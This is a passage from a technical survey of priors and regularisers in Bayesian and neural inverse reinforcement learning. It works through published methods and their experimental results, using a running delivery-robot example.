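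They also prove that under a uniform prior the walk converges in a number of steps that grows roughly with the square of the number of states N. The proof requires rewards no larger than a constant divided by N. They argue that this loses no generality, because rescaling the rewards afterwards doesn't change the optimal policy. But if β stays fixed, such small rewards make all actions nearly equally likely under the softmax. The demonstrations then hardly move the posterior away from the prior, so the guarantee is weakest when the demonstrations are meant to be informative.

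In practice the repeated planning is the main cost. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid it by sampling action values and working backwards to the rewards:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ the best action there. This needs only a sum over next states, while going from rewards to action values means solving the whole task. The prior still applies to R, with a correction for the change of variables. On a grid of 144 states, PolicyWalk needed 246 seconds for each effectively independent sample, and the new method, ValueWalk, needed 0.77. On harder control tasks with continuous states, ValueWalk still took between 2 and 19 hours, against a few minutes for a faster approximation that assumes a normal posterior.

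In a 3 × 3 grid example from the same paper, the full posterior shows which reward the demonstration leaves uncertain. The top right corner was a goal worth 10 that ended the task, and the cell beside it was a hazard worth −30. Bajgar and colleagues gave every state an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and recorded 50 steps of demonstration. The posterior concentrated around the true value in every state except the goal, where it covered both positive and mildly negative rewards. An expert might head for the corner because its reward is positive, or because ending the task there stops the losses from moving around the grid. The goal's reward could be negative only if the other rewards were too. Someone who knows that ordinary cells have zero reward could therefore rule out a negative goal reward by putting a tighter prior on those cells, without changing the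 prior on the goal.

### What the standard priors claim

Ramachandran and Amir suggest four priors, each of which treats the rewards of different states as independent draws from the same distribution. As printed, their Laplace density integrates to 2 and their Beta density lacks a constant factor. Neither affects a sampler that uses only density ratios, but the table gives the normalised forms.

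| Prior | Density for one state's reward r | Belief it expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 / (2R_max), for r between −R_max and R_max | The engineer knows only the range |
| Gaussian | exp(−r² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) | Most rewards are modest, and very large ones almost never occur |
| Laplace | exp(−abs(r) / b) / (2b) | Most rewards are negligible, but a few may be large |
| Beta(½, ½) | 1 / (π√(r(R_max − r))), for r between 0 and R_max | Rewards lie near the bottom or the top of the range |

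Ramachandran and Amir recommend either a Gaussian or a Laplace prior when most states have negligible rewards, but the Laplace makes large exceptions much more likely. With a standard deviation of 1 for both, the Laplace puts 13% of its probability within 0.1 of zero, against 8% for the Gaussian, and 0.35% more than 4 units from zero, against 0.006%. The Laplace therefore better matches an expert's belief that "most of the site is ordinary ground, but a few places are terrible."

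The Laplace prior can also make the MAP estimate of a weight exactly zero. Its log density falls at a constant rate of 1/b on either side of zero, so the estimate stays at zero unless the slope of the log likelihood there is steeper than 1/b. For the unseen stairs, that slope is zero, so the estimated weight is zero. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses sparsity and rank priors to choose among the rewards that explain a fully known policy. In its setting, each assignment of long-run values to every state and time step gives exactly one such reward, so choosing a reward amounts to choosing these values.

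Ramachandran and Amir intend the Beta prior for planning problems, in which most states have low rewards and a few goal states have high ones. The symmetric version they print doesn't quite match this description, because it puts 20% of its probability in the top tenth of the reward range and 20% in the bottom tenth, making goal states as likely as ordinary ones. An asymmetric version such as Beta(0.1, 0.9), whose mean is a tenth of R_max, would be closer.

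### Neighbouring states that share rewards

An independent prior can't express the belief that similar states have similar rewards. Ramachandran and Amir built a prior that expresses this belief for adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. Each state is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has the key and whether the door is locked. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one fact. Most facts don't affect the reward for an event (opening the treasure chest earns the same reward when the door is locked), so neighbours usually have similar rewards.

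To encode this they borrowed the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets whose atoms tend to align:

P(R) = (1/Z) exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s)).

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbours and the second over all states. J sets how strongly neighbours influence each other, H shifts all rewards up or down, and Z normalises the distribution.

To make neighbouring states likely to have the same reward, an engineer who copies the formula must choose a negative J or drop the minus sign. Suppose there are two neighbouring states, each reward is either +1 or −1, and H is 0. The product of the two rewards is 1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. With J = 0.5, the formula as printed gives agreement a probability of only 27%, the opposite of the intended belief. With J = −0.5, the probability is 73%. For the same reason, a positive H favours negative rewards.

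With continuous rewards, the product also makes the prior favour large rewards of the same sign, not just similar rewards. If J is −0.5, two neighbours with rewards of 1 are 1.65 times as probable as two neighbours with rewards of 0, although the rewards within each pair are identical. Without limits on the rewards, the prior can't be normalised. Replacing the product with the squared difference between neighbours' rewards would express similarity alone.

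Ramachandran and Amir generated dungeons from a database of common-sense knowledge and compared the Ising prior with uniform and Gaussian priors. They report that the Ising prior did significantly better, and a graph shows that its learned rewards were closer to the true ones. They compared only the error in the rewards, and many such errors don't affect behaviour, so the comparison doesn't establish that the agent would have played any better.

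### Rewards that depend on what happened earlier

Sometimes a reward depends on the past. A delivery robot should be rewarded at the door only if it has already collected the parcel, so its position alone doesn't determine the reward. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, represent such rewards with a reward machine, a small automaton that reads a label for each state the robot enters (such as "parcel" or "door"), gives a reward, and may change its internal state. Here two internal states would be enough, one for "no parcel yet" and one for "carrying the parcel".

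Even small problems have a great many possible machines, and most are needlessly complicated. Topper and colleagues' prior favours simple ones. For each combination of internal state and label, it assigns probability 3/4 to zero reward and 3/5 to staying in the same internal state, and spreads the rest evenly over the other rewards and states. With two possible rewards and three internal states, each extra non-zero reward or change of internal state makes a machine a third as probable. A complicated machine must therefore fit the demonstrations much better than a simple one to have a higher posterior probability.

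Averaging two automata makes no obvious sense, so Topper and colleagues look for a MAP estimate. They use simulated annealing, a random search that accepts fewer bad moves over time. Because they assume a nearly optimal expert (β = 50) and have thousands of recorded steps, the likelihood would far outweigh the prior. They therefore raise the likelihood, but not the prior, to the power 1/T. This counts each recorded step as 1/T of an observation, so the MAP estimate is for a deliberately discounted version of the data. In one task, with 10,000 steps and a final T of 300, the demonstrations counted for about 33 steps.

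Topper and colleagues tested the method on three grid tasks with noisy experts, keeping the best-scoring of three runs each time. The learner matched the expert at reaching a charging station (1.0 each) and beat it at delivering coffee (0.68 against 0.55). It also did better when one machine made coffee worth twice as much as the other's (2.0 against 1.37). A learner that works out the right reward can beat a noisy expert because it doesn't repeat the expert's mistakes. The team had begun with a uniform prior and say they found the simplicity prior useful, but they report no comparison between the two. The results therefore show that the whole method works, but not how much the prior contributes.

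### The priors inside other algorithms

Choi and Kim show that several IRL algorithms without an explicit prior in fact compute a MAP estimate under one. These algorithms maximise a score for how well the reward fits the demonstrations, sometimes combined with a preference for certain rewards. If the likelihood is proportional to exp(β × fit), the log posterior has the same form, and the preference becomes a log prior.

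| Algorithm | Measure of fit | Equivalent prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's method for sampled trajectories | Value of the demonstrations minus the best achievable value | Uniform |
| Maximum-margin planning, without its loss function | A power of the same difference | Gaussian |
| MWAL, a game-theoretic method | The learned policy's smallest lead over the expert on any feature | Uniform |
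| Policy matching | Minus the squared gap between predicted and observed action frequencies | Uniform |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Log probability of the demonstrated paths | Uniform |

The first row is consistent with Ramachandran and Amir's Laplace prior result because the two results concern different algorithms from Ng and Russell's paper. Ramachandran and Amir analyse the algorithm for an expert whose optimal policy the learner knows completely. Its objective penalises the sum of absolute rewards, and this penalty is the negative logarithm of a Laplace prior. Choi and Kim analyse the algorithm that works from sampled trajectories. It requires each weight to stay within fixed bounds but adds no further penalty, which corresponds to a uniform prior.

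For the delivery robot, four of the five algorithms would therefore treat every permitted stair weight as equally good, so the learned weight would depend on where the optimiser started. The Gaussian prior in maximum-margin planning would instead set the weight to zero.

### Choosing one reward function from the posterior

A planner usually needs a single reward function. Ramachandran and Amir favour the posterior mean, and they prove that its optimal policy has the smallest expected loss under the posterior. This holds because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the rewards, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward. The optimal policy for the mean reward therefore has the highest average value.

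Choi and Kim object that the mean averages over many rewards that contradict the demonstrations. Their example has five states in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, and the discount factor is 0.9, so an optimal expert always takes the first action. The learner is given the three middle rewards and must infer the other two from demonstrations of the optimal action in every state. Both are restricted to values between 0 and 1 and have normal priors centred on their true values with a standard deviation of 1.

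The MAP estimate gives the right policy, but the posterior mean wrongly makes the agent stay in the leftmost state for good. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean also sends the agent back from the second state.

The prior in this example is less accurate than it sounds. Truncating the two normal distributions at 0 and 1 moves their means to about 0.47 and 0.54. If a move off either end leaves the agent where it is, heading right from the leftmost state is optimal only when the left reward is at most about 0.26 times the right one. The true ratio is 0.1, but the ratio of the prior means is 0.87. The learner therefore starts out believing that both ends are about equally good, and a softmax likelihood from so few choices doesn't overcome that belief. This is consistent with Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, which guarantees the best average result over the learner's beliefs but not the best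 result for any particular true reward.

The MAP estimate can fail just as badly. Suppose the engineer is certain that stairs are never a benefit but has only a vague idea of how bad they are, and so uses the positive half of a normal distribution with scale 5 as the prior on w_S. This density is highest at zero, so the MAP estimate is 0, the shortcut has a cost of 4, and the robot takes the stairs. Using the mean instead, which is about 4, gives the shortcut a cost of 16, and the robot stays on the pavement. When the data give no information about a weight, the MAP estimate is the peak of the prior, which may be far from what the expert would call a typical value.

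Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates on a simulated racetrack, where the learner knew that reaching the goal mattered but not how the driver felt about speed or leaving the track. They centred the prior for the goal weight on 1 and the priors for the other weights on 0. For a driver who liked speed, the true weight on high speed was 0.10, but the posterior mean was 0.32 and the MAP estimate was 0.29, both about three times too high. The difference between the two estimates was fairly small, but it changed the behaviour a lot. The true reward's policy reached the goal in 20.4 steps on average, the MAP policy in 24.8 and the posterior-mean policy in 33.0, because an agent with too high a weight on speed keeps driving around the track.

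### What a correct prior gained

Choi and Kim measured the benefit of a correct prior more directly in grid experiments. They divided grids of 24 × 24 cells into square regions, each with its own reward weight, and drew the weights from a Gaussian centred on zero. The learner received ten trajectories of 50 steps. They computed the MAP estimate with a uniform prior and with the true Gaussian, using the same likelihood for both. The weight error is the distance between the learned and true weight vectors, and the value loss is how much worse the learned policy does under the true reward.

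| Number of weights | Weight error, uniform prior | Weight error, true prior | Value loss, uniform prior | Value loss, true prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 4.45 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 144 | 8.46 | 1.30 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 576 | 13.87 | 2.40 | 1.06 | 0.40 |

With 36 weights, the true prior cut the weight error by about four-fifths but left the value loss almost unchanged, because the weights learned with the uniform prior were quite different yet led to nearly the same behaviour. With 576 weights, one for each cell, ten short trajectories left many cells unvisited, and the true prior reduced the value loss by more than half. On the larger 32 × 32 grids, the value loss fell for all three weight counts, for example from 2.17 to 0.87 with 1,024 weights.

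The true prior may have reduced the weight error mainly by shrinking the weights towards zero, in which case the value loss is the better guide. Choi and Kim give the variance of the Gaussian as 0.1. With that variance, guessing zero for all 576 weights would produce an error of about 7.6. If 0.1 was really the standard deviation, the same guess would produce an error of about 2.4, almost exactly what the learner achieved. The errors at the larger sizes follow the same pattern.

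In the same experiments, the MAP estimate had a smaller weight error and value loss than the posterior mean in every comparison under the Gaussian prior. Under the uniform prior, the MAP estimate had the smaller value loss in three cases out of four, but the posterior mean always had the smaller weight error (3.27 against 4.45 with 36 weights). Choi and Kim write that the MAP estimate was consistently better on both measures, which is true only for the Gaussian prior.

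### Why a uniform prior isn't neutral

A uniform prior over rewards usually makes some behaviours more probable than others, although an engineer who knows nothing about the rewards might choose it to avoid influencing the result. Suppose a robot can leave a parcel at a gate and stop, or go on to a courtyard with two doors and leave it at either one. Walking carries no penalty, and the three drop-off points have independent rewards drawn from the same uniform distribution. Each point is equally likely to be the best, so before any demonstration the prior gives going on a 2/3 probability of being optimal, merely because two of the three points are in the courtyard.

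Lazzati and Metelli prove that this kind of bias can arise under each of the three common behaviour models: an optimal expert, the maximum causal entropy model and the action softmax. Their example for an optimal expert has two states with two actions each, and so four deterministic policies. A neutral prior would make each policy optimal with probability 1/4, but under a uniform prior on the four rewards, the probability that one of the policies is optimal approaches only 1/6 as the discount factor approaches 1.

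Rewards that depend only on the state can make the problem worse. Another of their examples has two states, with one action that stays in the current state and one that switches to the other. Always switching is optimal only if the two states have equal rewards, which has probability zero under a uniform prior.

For a noisy expert, the range of the prior matters as well. With one state, two actions and β = 1, an expert who picks the first action with probability p must have rewards that differ by log(p / (1 − p)). When both rewards lie between −1 and 1, the difference can't exceed 2, so the prior rules out any expert who picks one action more than 88% of the time, including the people at the delivery site, who took the pavement 90% of the time. Within this range, the prior gives more weight to experts who pick the two actions about equally often, because more pairs of rewards have a small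 difference than a large one.

Lazzati and Metelli's remedy is to spread the prior evenly over a different set of quantities. For an optimal expert, any reward that explains the policy has the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] + A(s, a),

where V is the long-run value of a state and A is the advantage of an action, which is zero for the expert's action and zero or negative for the others. They take a uniform prior over all rewards whose values and advantages stay within fixed bounds, with a correction for the way each policy stretches the volume of the set. Every deterministic policy then gets the same weight. The corresponding priors for noisy experts give equal weight to all policies that leave no action with too small a probability.

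These priors depend on the environment and the behaviour model, which would be odd for a belief about what people want. Lazzati and Metelli don't claim that real rewards follow these priors. They use them to pick a reasonable compromise when no domain knowledge is available. Their alternatives are to plan with any reward that fits, which often fails in a new environment, or to guard against the worst reward that fits, which can be too cautious and is hard to compute.

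The compromise is the centroid, the average of all rewards that both fit the demonstrations and lie within the bounds. Under the new priors it has a simple formula, so the learner needs no sampling. After rescaling, the reward for action a in state s is:

- for an optimal expert, 1 if a is the expert's action and 0 otherwise;
- for the maximum causal entropy model, log π(a | s), where π is the expert's policy;
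- for the action softmax, log π(a | s) minus the log probability of the expert's most likely action in s.

The formulas are simple because the bounds on V are symmetric around zero, so positive and negative values cancel in the average and only the advantages remain. At the robot's fork, the softmax version gives the pavement a reward of 0 and the grass a reward of log(0.1/0.9) = −2.2, so the centroid in effect rewards the robot for repeating what people did.

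This works in the original environment because an optimal policy for the centroid is also optimal for the true reward if the behaviour model is right. The formulas provide little information about states the expert never visited. For an optimal expert with five possible actions, the estimated reward is 1/5 for every action in an unvisited state, which is more than the 0 for an undemonstrated action in a visited one. Unseen stairs would get the same 1/5 as an unseen stretch of pavement. The estimators for the noisy models are more conservative and score an unvisited state as low as the least likely action.

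Lazzati and Metelli simulated the method on 10 × 10 grids with five actions. In the new environment, the arrow actions worked in reverse, so "left" moved the agent right, and in some runs certain cells were off limits. The centroid's policy closely resembled the mimic policy, whose visits to states and actions come closest to the expert's. The main difference was that the mimic gave more weight to the states the expert visited most, while the centroid treated all visited states equally.

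This comparison shows what the centroid does, but not whether it serves the expert's goals, since the mimic isn't the expert's true preference either. If the expert moved right to reach something there, an agent that repeats "right" in the reversed grid will walk away from it. Lazzati and Metelli note that Fu, Luo and Levine had considered the same log-probability reward, found that it could fail in new environments, and so added assumptions about the reward. Lazzati and Metelli's method also handles only tasks small enough to list every state, and they say the next step is to find structural assumptions for larger tasks.

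## Adding penalty terms to a neural cost function

A neural network can compute a cost from a robot's raw measurements, so nobody has to list features such as grass or stairs first, but experts no longer have an obvious way to express their beliefs. A prior on w_S has a clear meaning, whereas experts have no basis for choosing a prior on any one of a network's thousands of weights.

The most common penalty on a network is the sum of its squared weights. Suppose a small network multiplies an input x by b and then by a, so that the cost is abx. With a = b = 2, the cost is 4x and the penalty is 8. With a = 8 and b = 0.5, the cost is still 4x but the penalty is 64.25. With a = √8 and b = 0, the penalty is 8 again but the cost is zero everywhere. For a given cost function, training tends to find the weights with the smallest penalty, which here is twice the absolute slope, so the penalty discourages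 steep functions. But it can't encode a belief such as "cost should fall as the robot nears the door".

*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) argues against weight penalties because different weights can have drastically different effects on the cost. It instead penalises the sequence of costs that the network gives to the states along a path, since an expert can judge that sequence.

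### Guided cost learning

The method fits the maximum-entropy model. Its path probabilities are exp(−c(τ))/Z, where c(τ) is the total cost of path τ and Z adds up exp(−c) over all possible paths. A robot arm has infinitely many of these, so Finn and colleagues estimate Z from a sample. With N demonstrations τ_i and M sampled paths τ_j, the loss is

L = (1/N) Σ_i c(τ_i) + log [(1/M) Σ_j exp(−c(τ_j)) / q(τ_j)],

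where q(τ_j) is the probability density of sampling path τ_j. Dividing by q corrects for uneven sampling. If 90% of the sampled paths use the pavement and 10% cross the grass, each grass path counts nine times as much as a pavement path with the same cost. Minimising the loss lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of the sampled paths, especially those the network currently rates as cheap.

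Cheap paths contribute most to Z, and random sampling would rarely find them. The method therefore trains a controller alongside the cost:

1. Run the current controller and add its paths to the sample.
2. Update the cost network using the demonstrations and all samples so far.
3. Improve the controller slightly under the new cost, and repeat.

This procedure affects the cost of states that nobody has demonstrated. Finn and colleagues often continue training on a new version of the task, using the old demonstrations. If the delivery robot tried some stairs at a new site, the stair path would join the sample and training would raise its cost. In effect, the method would treat the stairs as if people had rejected them, although they never had the choice. That assumption is useful for stairs, but it would also raise the cost of a harmless ramp.

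In simulation, the networks had about 3,000 to 16,000 parameters and learned from 20 to 40 demonstrations, so the data left a lot undecided. Finn and colleagues added two penalties to the loss. The constant-rate penalty applies to demonstrations and sampled paths:

g_lcr(τ) = Σ_t [(c(x_{t+1}) − c(x_t)) − (c(x_t) − c(x_{t−1}))]².

The penalty is zero when the cost changes by the same amount at every step. It is based on the belief that cost changes gradually over time, and that rapid fluctuations usually mean the network has overfitted. Some tasks may need a cost that changes sharply, but slowly changing costs were good enough for every behaviour in the experiments.

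The monotonic penalty applies only to demonstrations:

g_mono(τ) = Σ_t [max(0, c(x_t) − c(x_{t−1}) − 1)]².

This penalty encodes the belief that someone trying to reach a target makes steady progress by some measure, though not necessarily in a straight line. Finn and colleagues describe it as encouraging the cost to fall at every step, but the printed formula is weaker because it does not penalise rises of up to 1. Changing the −1 to +1 would penalise every step on which the cost fell by less than 1.

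### A steady approach and a necessary detour

The table gives both penalties for two paths of six cells. The cost falls steadily along one path. On the other, builders have closed the pavement, so everyone has to cross two car park cells with costs of 11 and 12.

| Cost of each cell | Constant-rate penalty | Monotonic penalty as printed | Monotonic penalty without the 1 | Monotonic penalty with +1 |
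|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 8, 11, 12, 6, 0 | 78 | 4 | 10 | 20 |

On the detour, the cost changes by −2, +3, +1, −6 and −6. The printed monotonic penalty counts only the rise of 3, which gives (3 − 1)² = 4. The constant-rate penalty sums the squares of the differences between successive changes (5, −2, −7 and 0), which gives 78.

Suppose car parks are as bad as these numbers imply. Every open route crosses the same two cells, so their cost cancels out of the choice probabilities and the demonstrations provide no evidence for it. Training can then remove the monotonic penalty by lowering the two costs to between 8 and 6, in line with the cells on either side. As a result, the robot may cross a car park at the next site when it could have gone around it.

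The monotonic penalty helps more when the cost rises only because the network has learned a poor measure of progress. For example, if the network uses straight-line distance to the door, its cost rises whenever people walk away from the door to get around a wall. The penalty pushes the network towards the remaining walking distance, which falls at every step. An engineer considering this penalty should therefore check whether the demonstrators had to pass through anything bad.

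The constant-rate penalty is zero whether the cost rises or falls steadily, so it doesn't favour either direction. It also depends on the overall scale of the cost. Halving every cost on the detour cuts the penalty from 78 to 19.5, but under the maximum-entropy model it also makes people's choices look more random. A strong penalty can therefore lead the learner to underestimate how consistent the demonstrators were.

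### Evidence that path penalties help

Finn and colleagues tested guided cost learning on a real robot with 20 to 30 human demonstrations per task. Using this method, the robot put a plate into the correct slot of a dish rack every time, while it never did so using an earlier sampling method. In a pouring task, it got 84.7% of the almonds into the target cup, compared with 10% using the earlier method. Both methods used the same penalties, so these results don't show what the penalties contributed.

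The evidence on the penalties comes from two simulated tasks, moving a jointed arm to a target among obstacles and inserting a peg into a hole. Removing the constant-rate penalty made the results worse in all four settings tested, and the peg no longer went in. Removing the monotonic penalty made them worse in three of the four. The experiments didn't include a penalty on the weights for comparison, so they don't show that path penalties work better than that simpler option. The demonstrations came from a controller optimised for a known cost, which may have made steadier progress than a person would.

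The learned costs were reliable mainly near the paths used in training. When Finn and colleagues trained a new pouring controller from scratch on a learned cost, it got only 34% of the almonds into the cup. The dish-rack cost did transfer to new positions, with a 100% success rate.

*SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) keeps the smoothness penalty but allows progress to reverse. It learns a reward for boats playing capture-the-flag from pairs of games ranked by quality. A team can lose its lead, so the reward should sometimes fall. The loss function therefore pushes the reward for the final state of a won game above the rewards for the starting states, and the reward for the final state of a lost game below them, without requiring the reward to move in one direction in between.

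Crowley and colleagues penalise the absolute values of the first and second differences, while Finn and colleagues square the second differences. On the car-park detour, the absolute second differences add up to 14, and the sharpest bend accounts for half of that sum but 63% of the sum of squares. Absolute values therefore penalise an occasional abrupt change relatively less, much as a Laplace prior penalises large values less than a Gaussian one does. The penalty on first differences also discourages any change, including progress. A cost that falls from 10 to 0 without rising adds 10 to the sum, whether it falls gradually or all at once.

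In Crowley and colleagues' ablation, removing individual components made the reward noisier and less closely related to progress in the game. But the evidence is a set of reward curves from one game, with no numerical results. The team also ran real boats on the Charles River in Boston, where the boats won one game, lost one and drew one. Those boats used a policy copied directly from human demonstrations, so the games didn't test the learned reward or its penalties.

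*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) includes an ablation for costs with hand-chosen features. In an obstacle task, regularisation improved the paths, though some still hit obstacles. The full method worked best. When the cost for a simulated seven-jointed arm had many features, limits on the weights made the regulariser unnecessary.

### How the regulariser determines what the learner imitates

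A regulariser also determines which differences between the learner and the expert matter. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove this for any convex regulariser ψ(c) on the cost function c. Let ρ(s, a) be the discounted frequency with which a policy visits state s and takes action a. Learning a cost with the regulariser ψ and then planning with it gives the same policy as minimising

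ψ*(ρ_learner − ρ_expert) − H(π),

where H(π) is the entropy of the learner's policy, and

ψ*(d) = max_c [Σ c(s, a) d(s, a) − ψ(c)].

The function ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ. To understand it, imagine a critic who chooses a cost function c to make the learner look worse than the expert. The critic's score is the learner's expected cost minus the expert's, minus the penalty ψ(c). A difference between the learner and the expert therefore matters only if some cost function turns it into a gap in expected cost that is larger than the penalty.

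Suppose the expert takes the pavement at the robot's fork 90% of the time and the learner takes it 50% of the time. The table shows how four regularisers measure the difference. The squared-cost row follows from the formula and corresponds to a Gaussian prior, and Ho and Ermon discuss the others. The values are on different scales, so they can't be compared.

| Regulariser | Measure of difference | Value at the fork |
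|---|---|---|
| Constant, so every cost function is equally acceptable | Any mismatch is infinitely bad | Infinite |
| Half the sum of squared costs | Half the squared distance between visit frequencies | 0.16 |
| Only weighted sums of length and grass are allowed, with squared weights adding up to at most 1 | Distance between average feature values | 2.26 |
| The adversarial regulariser below | Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how easily a classifier can tell the two apart | 0.20 |

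With no regulariser, the learner has to match the recorded frequencies exactly. This is too strict when there are few demonstrations, because the learner would avoid everything that happens to be missing from them. A short feature list is too loose, because the learner can differ from the expert in anything the list leaves out.

Ho and Ermon point out that Finn and colleagues' penalties are convex, so the same result applies. A cost that falls steadily along the recorded paths is not penalised, however large it is, so in theory the learner must eliminate any difference from the expert that such a cost can reveal. Costs that fluctuate can still reveal other differences, but the critic is penalised for using them.

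The adversarial regulariser allows any cost function that is negative everywhere. For each state and action in the expert's data, it charges

g(c) = −c − log(1 − exp(c)),

and it takes the average. This charge is lowest at c = −log 2 ≈ −0.69 and grows without limit as the cost approaches zero. In practice, a classifier estimates the probability D that a state and action came from the learner, and the learner uses log D as its cost. The regulariser contains no knowledge about stairs or doors. Because it averages over expert data, it also puts no charge on the cost of states the expert never visited.

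This method matched or came close to the expert on most of nine simulated control tasks, and it almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance on the harder ones. It isn't designed to produce a reusable cost, though, because when the learner matches the expert perfectly, D is ½ everywhere and the cost is constant. Fu and colleagues tried to solve this problem with the state-only reward described earlier. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still presents adversarial imitation in terms of the conjugate.

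Requiring every cost to be negative can add an unintended assumption that longer episodes are better, because a negative cost is a positive reward and the learner collects more of it the longer an episode lasts. This would reward a delivery robot for not arriving. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, studied five tasks in which longer episodes usually did mean better behaviour, for example because an episode ended when the robot fell over. An always-positive reward did much better than the alternatives on these tasks, but the advantage disappeared once the learner had an explicit state for the end of an episode. They conclude that the reward's bias, more than imitation, had driven much of the learning.

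### Expert rules with parts left to learn

An expert may state a rule without being able to define every term in it. For example, a site manager can tell a robot to avoid mud but can't write a formula that recognises mud in a camera image. Posterior regularisation turns such a rule into a penalty, and *Deep Generative Models with Learnable Knowledge Constraints* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) extends the method so that the undefined terms can be learned.

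Let p(x) be the model's current probability of producing x, and let f(x) be a score that is higher when x follows the rule better. The method introduces a second distribution q and minimises

KL(q ‖ p) − α E_q[f(x)],

where KL measures how far q is from p, E_q is the average under q, and α sets the strength of the rule. The solution is

q(x) = p(x) exp(α f(x)) / Z.

Training then moves p towards q, and the process repeats. Suppose a model chooses a route with stairs half the time, and the rule scores stairs at −1 and other routes at 0. With α = 2, q gives stairs a probability of 0.5e⁻² / (0.5e⁻² + 0.5), or about 12%. The model learns to avoid stairs, but it can still use them if the rest of its training loss favours them strongly enough.

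If part of f is a trainable network, such as a mud detector, Hu and colleagues train it by treating f as the reward in maximum-entropy IRL. Training raises f on real examples and lowers it on samples from q, so the rule learns what distinguishes the two. Maximising f on samples from q alone would train the rule to score highly whatever the model already produces.

The tests used images and text, not demonstrations of behaviour. In one task, a model had to draw a given person in a new pose, and the rule required each body part to match the same part in the true image. A network identified the body parts. On a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match, the base model scored 0.676. Adding the rule raised the score to 0.679 when the network was fixed and to 0.727 when it could learn. In a sentence-completion task, the learned rule lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 30.30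 to 28.69. Training the rule on the model's own samples instead raised perplexity to 31.27.

A learnable rule can also lose its original meaning. Training rewards whatever separates demonstrations from samples, so a mud detector might learn to recognise shade if people tended to avoid shade too. An engineer would need to keep some labelled images of mud to check for this.

### Known signs and monotone networks

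Experts often know the direction of an effect but not its size. For example, more stairs should never lower a route's cost. *A Roadmap to Domain Knowledge Integration in Machine Learning* (Das Gupta and Sheng, 2022) describes penalties for this kind of knowledge and for known ranges. If situation x₁ should cost no more than situation x₂, the monotonicity penalty is max(0, c(x₁) − c(x₂)). If a value y should lie between L and U, the range penalty is max(0, L − y) + max(0, y − U).

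An engineer can apply these penalties to undemonstrated situations, such as the same cell with and without stairs. This gives the learner information about unseen stairs, which a penalty along demonstrated paths can't do. However, specifying only the direction of the effect isn't enough, because a stair weight of zero satisfies the monotonicity penalty and the robot still takes the stairs. If the expert also says that each stair cell adds at least 5 to the cost, a range penalty on that extra cost would keep the robot on the pavement.

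*DIM* (2025) tested monotonicity penalties on expert-chosen features in ordinary supervised learning. It reports consistent improvements on synthetic and real datasets, with moderate penalties working best. How to choose the penalty strength is covered later.

An engineer can also build the direction of an input's effect into the network. If every weight is zero or positive and every activation function is increasing, raising an input can never lower the output. *I Know Therefore I Score* (2022) keeps the weights positive by storing the logarithm of each one and exponentiating it before use. If raising an input x between 0 and 1 should lower the score, the method replaces x with 1 − x. It learns scores from experts' rules without demonstrations, but the same construction could represent a cost.

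This guarantees the direction of the effect even where there are no data, but its size may still be arbitrary. Suppose the robot stores the logarithm of w_S and starts it at 0. The weight then starts at 1 and stays there if no demonstrations include stairs. The shortcut has a cost of 7 and the pavement has a cost of 10, so the robot again takes the stairs.

One baseline in Ho and Ermon's experiments has known signs, because it learns a weighted average of features in which no weight can be negative. It mostly came close to the expert on the simple control tasks, but did worse than choosing actions at random on the simulated ant. Another baseline, which allowed negative weights, also failed on the ant, so the problem may have been the features rather than the restriction on signs.

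Restricting the weights can make training harder. *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) notes that hard limits on weights can lead to worse solutions, and that some monotone networks have negative weights, so requiring non-negative weights excludes some functions that meet the expert's requirement. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) adds that with bounded activation functions, poor initialization can make the gradients vanish, and it proposes a design that avoids this.

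### Smoothness across similar states

The constant-rate penalty compares costs at successive times. A gradient penalty instead limits how fast the network's output changes with its inputs, which expresses the belief that similar states have similar costs. The usual version penalises the squared difference between the slope at sampled inputs and 1. Spectral normalisation has a related effect without adding a penalty. It divides each weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, so no layer can magnify a small difference in its inputs.

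The belief that cost changes gradually with position can be wrong at a boundary. Suppose the robot's position is in metres and the slope of its cost can't exceed 1. A point on the pavement and a point 0.2 metres away in the road can then differ in cost by at most 0.2, even if the road is far more dangerous. An input that is 1 on the road and 0 elsewhere would allow a difference of about 1. The units matter too, because measuring position in centimetres with the same slope limit would allow a difference of 20.

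*Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) made a strong case for this kind of limit, known as a Lipschitz bound. The broader comparison by Orsini and colleagues, who trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks using seven ways to regularise the classifier, was less favourable to gradient penalties. Spectral normalisation was the best overall, and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and weight decay (a penalty on weight size) often did as well as gradient penalties. On the easier tasks, agents did very well with no explicit regulariser.

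The good results for weight decay are compatible with Finn and colleagues' objection to it. A penalty on weights also discourages steep functions, as the tiny network showed, and this may be enough to keep a classifier useful during training. Orsini and colleagues measured how well the agents performed in the environment they trained in, but didn't test whether the learned cost would work elsewhere.

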